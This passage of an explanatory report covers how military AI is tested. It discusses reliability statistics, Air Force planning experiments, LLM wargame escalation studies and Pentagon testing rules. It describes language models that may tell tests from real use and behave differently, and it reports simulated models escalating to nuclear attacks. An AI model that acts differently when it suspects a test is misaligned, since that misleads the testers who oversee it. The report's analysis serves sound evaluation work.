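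Unlike a howitzer, a language model may also be able to tell a test from real work. A model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen many exam questions and wargames. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and never mentioned a simulation. Still, a model could take the countries' colour names and the fixed list of 27 moves as signs of a game.

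If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, the measured error rate is wrong. Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 test cases as tests and makes no mistakes on those, but gets 10 percent of the rest wrong. The testers would measure an error rate of 4 percent, while users would see 10 percent. Testing could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model acts more recklessly in a crisis it thinks is a game than in one it thinks is real. Testers can reduce the problem by hiding test cases in a model's ordinary work.

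### Right half the time

Even a sound test can mislead people who mistake a capability score for a reliability score. A model that finishes a long, difficult job half the time is impressive, but few officers would want a staff member who failed that often.

The gap is easiest to see with a job made up of many steps. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, then:

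chance of finishing a job of *n* steps correctly = pⁿ

The table shows how long a job can be before the chance of success falls to a given level.

| Chance of finishing the job correctly | Longest job at 99% per step | Longest job at 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| 80% | 22 steps | 44 steps |
| 95% | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| 99% | 1 step | 2 steps |

Under this formula, the longest job a model can complete with 80 percent success is about a third as long as the longest it can complete with 50 percent success. Halving the error rate doubles every number in the table. A developer could then announce that the model completes jobs of 138 steps, based on a 50 percent success rate, while an officer who needs 95 percent success could only give it jobs of up to ten steps.

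The formula does not account for the fact that real models sometimes correct their mistakes, or that some steps are harder than others. The gap for a given model may therefore be wider or narrower than the formula predicts, so testers have to measure it at the level of success the job requires.

### Machines that write battle plans

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments in which software helped officers plan air operations. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools for the second and third experiments. The second involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets, and the teams had two weeks to write the software for it. The third involved more complicated plans, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship.

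| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3: time taken | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3: plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The software planned quickly in the second experiment, but it made mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the project as saying the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as assigning a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, an example the general gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But the officers also made mistakes. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with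 human performance". It adds that one correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

Equal accuracy at much higher speed is an achievement, but it leaves people with many more solutions to check. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. A commander needs only a few good plans for each problem, so the software also has to rank the good ones first, and average accuracy does not measure whether it does.

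The third experiment favours the machine much more clearly. Henley reports the 97 and 48 percent figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and says the team saw no hallucinations (false information that an AI model makes up). The officers and the software had received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under time pressure, the officers forgot or misremembered parts of it, but the best software did not.

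In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge of the experiment gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the officers' normal training, and one participant had only two years' training. The officers also worked on an unclassified imitation of their usual systems. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data in the briefing so its software could read it, which may not be possible in a war. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

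Some of these conditions are fair, because people in wars are also tired and face unfamiliar problems, and a planning tool is most valuable when its users face problems they don't know how to solve. But the result does not show that the software would beat experienced planners at their usual work. Another weakness was that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The third experiment may therefore have given the software fewer chances to repeat the infrared mistake.

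The 97 percent is also the score of the best tool, and the best of several scores is partly luck. If seven tools were all really 85 percent accurate and each produced 30 plans, the top one would score 93 percent or more about two times in three. Henley does not give the number of plans or the other tools' scores. Luck probably does not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, unless the judges looked at very few plans. But an army that buys the winner should expect it to do somewhat worse next time.

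A plan can also be valid without being good. Judges can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel and whether its weapon suits the target, but it is harder to tell whether the plan would beat an enemy who reacts. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from CNAS, the Washington think tank that published Danzig's report, warns that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations.

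### Advice without an answer key

Advice on strategy is even harder to score. Suppose an adviser recommends a blockade, the president orders one and the other side backs down. The blockade may have worked, or the other side may have been about to back down anyway. Nobody can rerun the crisis without the blockade to find out. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises, where they can at least count what the models do.

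In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, eight imaginary countries dealt with each other for 14 turns. The same language model played all eight. On each turn it chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels and gave each one a score:

score = 2ˣ − 4, where x is the level from 1 to 6

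De-escalation scored −2, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear action 60. The team ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios. The results here are for the scenario that began without a conflict.

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 |
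| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 1.2 |

A model's average score does not show how often it used nuclear weapons, which matters most when choosing a model. GPT-4-Base, which had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, took 17 times as many nuclear actions as GPT-3.5. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Its average score is still slightly lower than GPT-3.5's, because GPT-3.5's points came mostly from milder actions. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table, but it also used nuclear weapons occasionally.

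These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept. Elbaum and Panter (2025) used the same game in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* to argue against alarm. They took a small model without much safety training and made simple changes that any user could make. In one version, they told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, which added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. The average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and the nuclear attacks stopped. In another version, lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, cut the score by 48 percent.

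Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. The first result supports them, since a model that escalates less when told to think about de-escalation is doing as its user asks. The second is less reassuring, because changing the temperature setting nearly halved the score even though the setting contains no information about the crisis. A test at one setting is therefore poor evidence about another. The score also does not distinguish wise restraint from giving in. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether countries achieved their aims, and a country that did nothing would score zero.

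Payne's games added an opponent to beat. Three models from early 2026 or before played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they would do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline and others could go on for up to 40 turns. Leaving out the three games in which a model played itself, the results were:

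| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 held back and lost in games without a deadline, but became far more aggressive when there was one. The median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

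The game's rules partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game, so escalating was often good play. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of risk. The rules cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.2 passed up the rewards of escalation in the open-ended games. But the high rate is weak evidence of what a model would advise when nuclear war would have real consequences.

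The games also included random accidents that made an action more extreme than the player had chosen. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Some of the paper's own footnotes wrongly list all-out war as the model's choice, which shows how easily a tester can blame a model for an outcome the test caused.

The deadline effect is striking but uncertain. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's two records would still differ this much by chance about one time in 16. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so the stories may have caused some of the change. Becoming bolder as time runs out is not necessarily a fault either, since a human leader might do the same.

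Payne had no human players to compare with the models, but *Human vs. Machine* compared its models with human experts and found that they agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and preferences, and the discussions they wrote had little real exchange between the characters. According to Payne's summary of the study, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Rivera and colleagues likewise note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than the models in their study.

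But a model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong. The experts were also playing a game in which nobody would die, and no one knows whose moves would have ended a real crisis better. The comparison is more useful to an army that wants a model to stand in for human players or staff, because human answers are then the standard.

### If a person makes the decision

Supporters of AI advisers can reply that all these games test the wrong thing, because the models acted alone, while a real adviser would make suggestions to an officer who can ignore them. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. An officer who read "We have it! Let's use it" would reject the advice. They could add that staff would learn to write better instructions, as Elbaum and Panter did.

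This is a good reason not to read the rate of nuclear attacks in a game as a forecast. The officer provides more protection on some questions than on others. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's programme for battle networks, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for restricted uses in which operators have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. An experienced planner can see that an infrared weapon is the wrong choice under cloud, but nobody has the same kind of intuition about whether a rival will back down.

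An officer will probably reject absurd advice, but a slight bias is harder to notice. Suppose that in 50 disputes a human staff would recommend the firmer option 20 times, and an AI adviser recommends it 30 times. Each of the ten extra recommendations comes with sensible reasons, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time has no grounds to reject any. The earlier formula for the errors a reviewer leaves can't be used here, because it requires someone to identify which recommendations were wrong.

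A better experiment would test the adviser the way an army plans to use it. Organisers could give many groups of officers the same crisis, let a randomly chosen half of the groups consult the model, and compare the decisions. They could also vary the model's settings and the wording of its instructions, to see whether changes that should not matter affect the officers' decisions. The experiment would show whether the adviser made officers more aggressive, though it could not show which group chose better.

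## How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Suppose an army tests a program that labels trucks as civilian or military, and the program labels 300 in a row correctly. That is encouraging, but a program that mislabels one truck in 500 on average would do the same more than half the time. The army can still use the result to work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

### No failures in n trials

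If the program fails each trial with probability *p*, and no result affects any other, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give the clean run a chance below 5 percent. The highest value that remains is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

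p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in their own operations. The first two rows of the table use the exact formula given in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots.

| Trials without a failure | Claim about the failure rate |
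|---|---|
| 20 | Under 13.9% |
| 50 | Under 5.8% |
| 300 | Under 1% |
| 3,000 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | Under 1 in a million |

A program with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass all 300 trials at most 5 percent of the time. If an army tests 20 programs with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, it should expect about one of them to pass. Passing therefore does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that a program's failure rate is under 1 percent.

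The test can also reject good programs. One that fails once in 200 trials on average meets the 1 percent standard, but has a 22 percent chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. The army could plan a longer test that allows some failures. It would need about 470 trials to support a claim of "under 1 percent" with one failure, or 630 with two.

### Thirty errors in 300

When a program does make mistakes, its true error rate could be higher or lower than the rate in the test. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 percent of such ranges contain the true rate. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula that works for small samples. With *e* as the error rate in the test and *z* = 1.96:

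limits = [e + z²/2n ± z√(e(1 − e)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a system makes 30 errors in 300 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate runs from 7.1 to 13.9 percent. If the Israeli army's reported check of Lavender had found 30 wrong names in a sample of 300, a list of 10,000 could have contained from about 710 to 1,390 wrong names. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. With 120 errors in 1,200 trials, the interval runs from 8.4 to 11.8 percent.

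Many AI researchers use a simpler formula, e ± 1.96√(e(1 − e)/n). If the program makes no mistakes, the range has zero width, as if the researchers were certain that it never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, its "95 percent" ranges contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They consider it adequate for tests with thousands of questions, but specialised tests often have fewer than a hundred.

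### How war breaks the assumptions

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 trials are pictures from 30 drone flights, 100 from each. Pictures from one flight share the same weather, camera and terrain. In the extreme case, the program labels all the pictures from a flight correctly or all of them wrongly. The army then has only 30 independent trials, and a test with no errors supports a claim that the error rate is under 1 in 10, instead of under 1 in 1,000.

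Real tests usually fall between these extremes. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing tests of language models, cites work by Miller reporting that when a test asks a model the same question repeatedly, the correct standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) can be more than three times the one researchers typically report. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, a threefold difference means that 3,000 trials give only about as much precision as 330 independent ones.

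The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose 2,990 of the 3,000 clean trials took place by day and ten at night. The ten night trials support only the claim that the failure rate at night is under 26 percent, and that limit is the relevant one if the enemy starts moving only at night. Drug researchers apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

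Errors in war may also come in clusters. A program that makes 100 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong might make a mistake every ten days. Or it might make none for 99 days and ten on the hundredth, when an enemy unit arrives with unfamiliar vehicles. A test that ended on day 99 would have 9,900 trials without an error, and would seem to support a failure rate below 1 in 3,000.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical guarantees about AI agents, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test. Running more trials of the same kind does not solve this. An army would often learn more from 300 trials on separate flights than from 3,000 pictures taken on 30 flights.

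### A month to test each model

If an army has to clear each new AI model within 30 days, it must score 100 trials a day, including weekends, to complete 3,000. At ten minutes each, that takes almost 17 hours a day. Software can score labelled photographs overnight, but somebody has to judge each battle plan. A team judging ten plans a day will have only 300 results by the deadline, enough to support a claim that under 1 percent of the model's plans are unsound if all 300 are sound.

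If the program makes a mistake on day 20 and its developers fix it, the testers have ten days left to test a new version that has had no trials. They can rerun the old cases, but the developers may have fixed the program only for those cases.

### Failure rates too low to measure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a much stricter standard, under which critical systems on an airliner should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

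Engineers are unlikely to avoid lengthy testing by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, but on less than 0.1 percent after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

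Another idea is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. No practical test could rule out such joint failures in highly reliable versions, because if they happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not show one.

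Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough to show that it meets the aviation standard. The exception is hard to apply to AI that advises on a few crises a year, because testers also have to know whether each answer is right, and advice on strategy usually has no answer key.

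Most military AI does not need to meet the aviation standard. A truck detector that erred once in 1,000 pictures would do far better than Maven's published figures, and an army could check that error rate with a few thousand well-chosen trials. The problem is serious for rare errors that do enormous harm, such as a false warning of a nuclear attack. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming for software in general are "relatively modest".

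### Billions of miles

Driverless cars raise the same problem, though their developers can at least test them every day in the conditions where people will use them. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher, a figure that follows from the rule of three.

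| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

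Companies have since put driverless cars on the road and learned from their use. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reports that Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. That is enough to learn a good deal about crashes and injuries, but it is only a seventh of the 275 million miles in the table. An army cannot collect a comparable record of use in peacetime.

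### Evidence besides trials

Testers can include evidence from earlier versions of a program. Suppose the earlier versions made 10 mistakes in 2,000 trials, and the new one makes none in 300. Pooling the results gives 10 mistakes in 2,300 trials, or 0.43 percent. If the new version is very different, they could count each old trial as a tenth of a new one. The estimate would then be 1 mistake in 500 trials, or 0.2 percent.

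*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* supports using all the available information and warns that relying on 95 percent upper bounds may lead to worse decisions. For example, an army might reject a new program because its upper bound is 1 percent, and keep an old method that it knows fails 0.8 percent of the time, even though the best estimate for the new program is 0.2 percent. This is a good reason not to treat the upper bound as the expected error rate. But a program's promoters could use generous assumptions about old versions to make a few trials look like strong evidence. Testers should decide how much weight to give the earlier evidence before the new trials begin, and also publish the result without it.

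For a small component, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that it meets its specification for every possible input. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. They make a similar point about reliability analysis, which requires a design with few interacting parts. A neural network with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers is a poor candidate for proof. A simple program that blocks any strike on a protected location is a better one. The proof would show only that the program always follows its list of protected places, so the program would still have allowed a strike on the school at Minab if nobody had put the school on the list.

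Stress tests find failures faster than random trials because testers look for conditions likely to cause them, such as smoke, damaged sensors or planted instructions. Because these cases are unusually hard, the results can't be converted into an overall failure rate unless someone knows how common the conditions are. If heavy smoke occurs on 1 mission in 1,000 and a program fails on 20 percent of those missions, smoke adds 1 failure per 5,000 missions. That figure would be too low if the enemy learned to make smoke, because smoke would then be more common.

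Limiting use can also close the gap between the trials and the claim. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. An army that has tested a detector only by day could ban its use at night. This works only if somebody notices when the conditions change. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, aviation and nuclear systems often switch to a safe mode when uncertainty is too high. A program that reports high confidence when it is wrong, as the Air Force's experimental detector did, would not switch when it should.

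After an army fields a program, it can check a random sample of the program's decisions and count each one as a new trial. Checking ten a day gives 300 trials a month under real conditions, provided the checkers have evidence that the program did not use. Drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. An army that counted only reported mistakes would have a similar problem, because many people who know of a wrong strike have no way to report it. Either way, monitoring finds mistakes only after they happen.

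### Comparing the machine with people

An army choosing between software and analysts may not need to know whether the software fails less than once in 1,000 cases. It needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, and how serious they are. If the analysts' true error rate is *h*, the software's is *m*, and each gets a separate random set of cases, the number of cases each needs is roughly:

n ≈ 6.2 × [h(1 − h) + m(1 − m)] ÷ (h − m)²

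The 6.2 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the software's advantage, and a 5 percent chance of finding an advantage if the two are equally good. If the analysts are wrong 10 percent of the time, the numbers are:

| Software's true error rate | Cases needed for each |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 340 |
| 8% | About 2,500 |
| 9% | About 10,600 |

A large advantage is therefore much easier to demonstrate than a small one. Kalra and Paddock found that showing a 5 percent reduction in road deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving, compared with 11 billion for a 20 percent reduction.

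The army might also accept software that is slightly worse than its analysts because it is much faster. Testers would then only have to show that the software is not worse by more than an agreed margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. With a margin of two percentage points, testers would need about 630 cases instead of 2,500 for software with a true error rate of 8 percent. But the army might then adopt software that makes more mistakes than its analysts.

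Testing analysts and software on the same cases can further reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose both label the same 300 pictures. Both get 21 wrong, the analysts alone get 9 wrong, and the software alone gets 2 wrong. Only the 11 pictures that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If the two were equally good, the software would be right on at least 9 of those 11 about 3 percent of the time. If they had labeled separate sets of 300 pictures and made the same 30 and 23 errors, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16 percent of the time. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents that control networks, uses this method to compare designs under identical faults. An army with 30 days could use it to compare a new model with the old one.

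The human error rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that beat the older figure might not beat the newer one. Armies often have no measured error rate, as with the soldiers' judgment that PCASS was supposed to improve on. They can also make software look good by comparing it with inexperienced staff, or with experts working on unfamiliar problems.

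Even if human analysts and a program have the same average error rate, their errors may be distributed differently. If 100 analysts each work in a different town, an unfamiliar kind of truck may fool some of them, while 100 copies of the program may all mistake it for a rocket launcher on the same morning. Testers should therefore compare error rates on the worst days as well as the averages.

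## The testing rules and who can enforce them

Knowing how many trials an AI system needs does little good unless someone is required to run them and someone can stop the system if it fails. The US Department of Defense has published detailed testing rules, but officials wrote the strictest ones for weapons, and these don't cover the chatbots that now help plan attacks.

Suppose the US Army wants three products: an armed drone that finds and attacks rocket launchers by itself, a program that flags launchers in pictures from unarmed drones, and a chatbot that reads reports and drafts a plan of attack. A mistake by any of them could kill a family in a truck, but the Army would have to test them under different rules.

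### The armed drone

The drone comes under Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, includes the text of the January 2023 revision as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

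Both kinds have to pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Their design must also let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack.

An autonomous weapon also needs a senior review, in which three top officials must approve it before formal development begins and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect a base or a ship from a sudden or massed attack. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, does that kind of job. If the military need is urgent, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

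The directive leaves out cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, explained that other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

The directive also doesn't cover the Army's other two products, because neither is a weapon. But if the Army built the picture program into a missile battery's controls, the combination would be a semi-autonomous weapon, and the testing rules would apply.

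### The picture program

Two documents that the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issued on 9 December 2024 cover the picture program. The general one, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), applies to systems and services that the department buys through its normal acquisition system, including secret ones. Testers must use a version like the one the troops will get, with trained operators and a realistic enemy. The plan must allow time to fix faults and check the fixes before the next buying decision.

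The other is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI. Its procedure first requires developers and testers to divide the data into four sets.

| Set of pictures | What it is for | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the program | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it is learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished program | Yes |
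| Independent test | Measuring how it performs in realistic conditions | No |

The independent set matters most, because a company can't tune its program to pictures the company has never seen. None of those pictures may appear in the other sets. Some must differ from anything in the training data, to test how well the program works under distribution shift. Testers can also expand the set over time, but the manual does not require them to.

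Testers may then examine the model on its own. The test plan has to include the model's "precision" and "recall", the AI field's terms for predictive value and sensitivity. Precision depends on the base rate, so the test will overstate it if launchers are more common in the test pictures than in the field.

Testers must test the model as part of the whole system. They load it onto the equipment that troops will use and watch operators work with it, to see whether they can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. They also attack the model, for instance by planting false examples in its training data.

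Testing continues after the Army fields the program. The manual requires a plan for spotting changes that call for a new test, such as a new sensor. Testers must be able to tell quickly when incoming pictures have started to differ from earlier ones. They also help set up ways to switch the program off or return to an earlier version.

This demanding procedure deals with many of the problems that make AI hard to test, but it sets no maximum error rate. The officials who write each system's requirements decide how well it has to perform, so a system can easily pass a thorough test if its requirements are weak. The director of DOT&E has to approve any departure from the manual for systems on the office's oversight list.

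### The chatbot

The manual excludes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense plans to add both when test procedures for them mature. Oddly, the manual still tells test planners to allow for "hallucinations", a typical fault of the generative models it excludes.

The exclusion is defensible, because ordering a test that nobody knows how to run would only produce paperwork. But it leaves the Army without an official procedure for operationally testing a kind of AI that it is adopting very quickly. If the Army buys the chatbot through the normal acquisition system, the general instruction still requires a realistic test, but it doesn't explain how to score a battle plan.

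The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks, including the one on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, describe methods that a chatbot's testers could use. The guidebooks are advisory, so a programme manager can ignore them.

| Rule | Armed drone | Picture program | Chatbot | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Deputy secretary, for the senior review only |
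| Instruction 5000.98 | Covered | Covered | Covered | The department, except for duties set by law |
| Manual 5000.101 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | DOT&E's director, for systems on the oversight list |
| 2025 guidebooks | Advice | Advice | Advice | Nobody needs to |

(The second and third rows assume that the Army uses the normal acquisition system, and that the drone and the picture program use no excluded kind of AI.)

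The department has been stricter about chatbots that write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as rigorously as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and the team must record which model and version it used. The testing manual has no similar requirement for chatbot-written battle plans.

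### Rules in other countries

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, its November 2024 policy on dependable AI. The policy covers AI throughout the ministry, so it would apply to both the chatbot and the drone. Each part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life. The riskiest projects go to ministers. But the ministry enforces the policy itself, and Parliament has not created an independent tester like the one in the Pentagon.

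NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Under the reliability principle, members should define each use of an AI system and test it for that use throughout its life. NATO has no power to stop a member that skips this testing.

The main international duty to examine new weapons comes from Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A country that has joined the agreement must determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" it develops or adopts. The United States never joined, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

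A legal review is different from a test, but the lawyer doing the review may need test results. The law forbids attacks that cannot be aimed at a military target, and nobody can judge whether the Army's drone meets that standard without knowing how often it mistakes a tractor for a launcher. Article 36 doesn't require governments to publish their reviews, and few do. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that only drafts plans counts as a "means or method of warfare".

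China has published principles but, as far as outsiders know, nothing like the American manual. In a 2021 position paper, it called for people to keep control of weapons that use AI. The next year, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined very narrowly as lethal weapons that nobody controls or can switch off, that attack indiscriminately and that develop on their own. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't learn from any of these documents what tests a Chinese targeting program has to pass.

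A treaty on autonomous weapons is still years away. In November 2026, members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a five-day review conference. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

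The members settled for a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" after more than a decade of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before.

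The experts' subject is lethal autonomous weapons. Even a binding treaty might therefore leave out software that recommends a target to a person.

### A tester who reports to Congress

All the American rules above except the guidebooks are binding orders, but most come from the department that wants to field the systems. Congress tried to deal with this conflict of interest in 1983.

Before 1983, the services ran the field tests of weapons they wanted to buy. The Pentagon official who oversaw those tests worked for the head of research and engineering, who was also responsible for developing weapons. Critics in Congress complained that bad results did not reach them. The 1983 law therefore created DOT&E and kept it separate from weapons development. The president appoints its director with Senate confirmation, and the director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary.

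The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was one of the weapons that worried the critics. The Army wanted it to protect tanks from planes and helicopters, and mounted two 40-millimetre guns and a radar on an old tank chassis. The radar had trouble telling helicopters from clutter on the ground. At a demonstration in 1982, the guns reportedly swung towards the stand where visiting officers sat. The Army still went ahead with production.

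The new office's first director started in 1985, and the gun went through realistic tests that year. In August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun. He concluded that it did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify the cost. The law creating the test office came two years before the cancellation, though people sometimes cite the cancellation as the reason for the office.

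The director has no veto over purchases, so the decision to stop the gun was also Weinberger's. By law, the director must approve the test plan before a major programme's operational test can begin. Before full production, the Pentagon must finish the test and the director must report on it. The Pentagon can then buy the weapon even if the report is damning. It approved full production of the JSTARS radar aircraft five days after DOT&E had told Congress in a report that the system was unsuitable.

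The director has some choice about what to oversee and could put a targeting chatbot on the oversight list even if it cost little, but someone in the office would then have to examine it.

### Half the staff

On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from about 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support, which had supplied much of its technical expertise.

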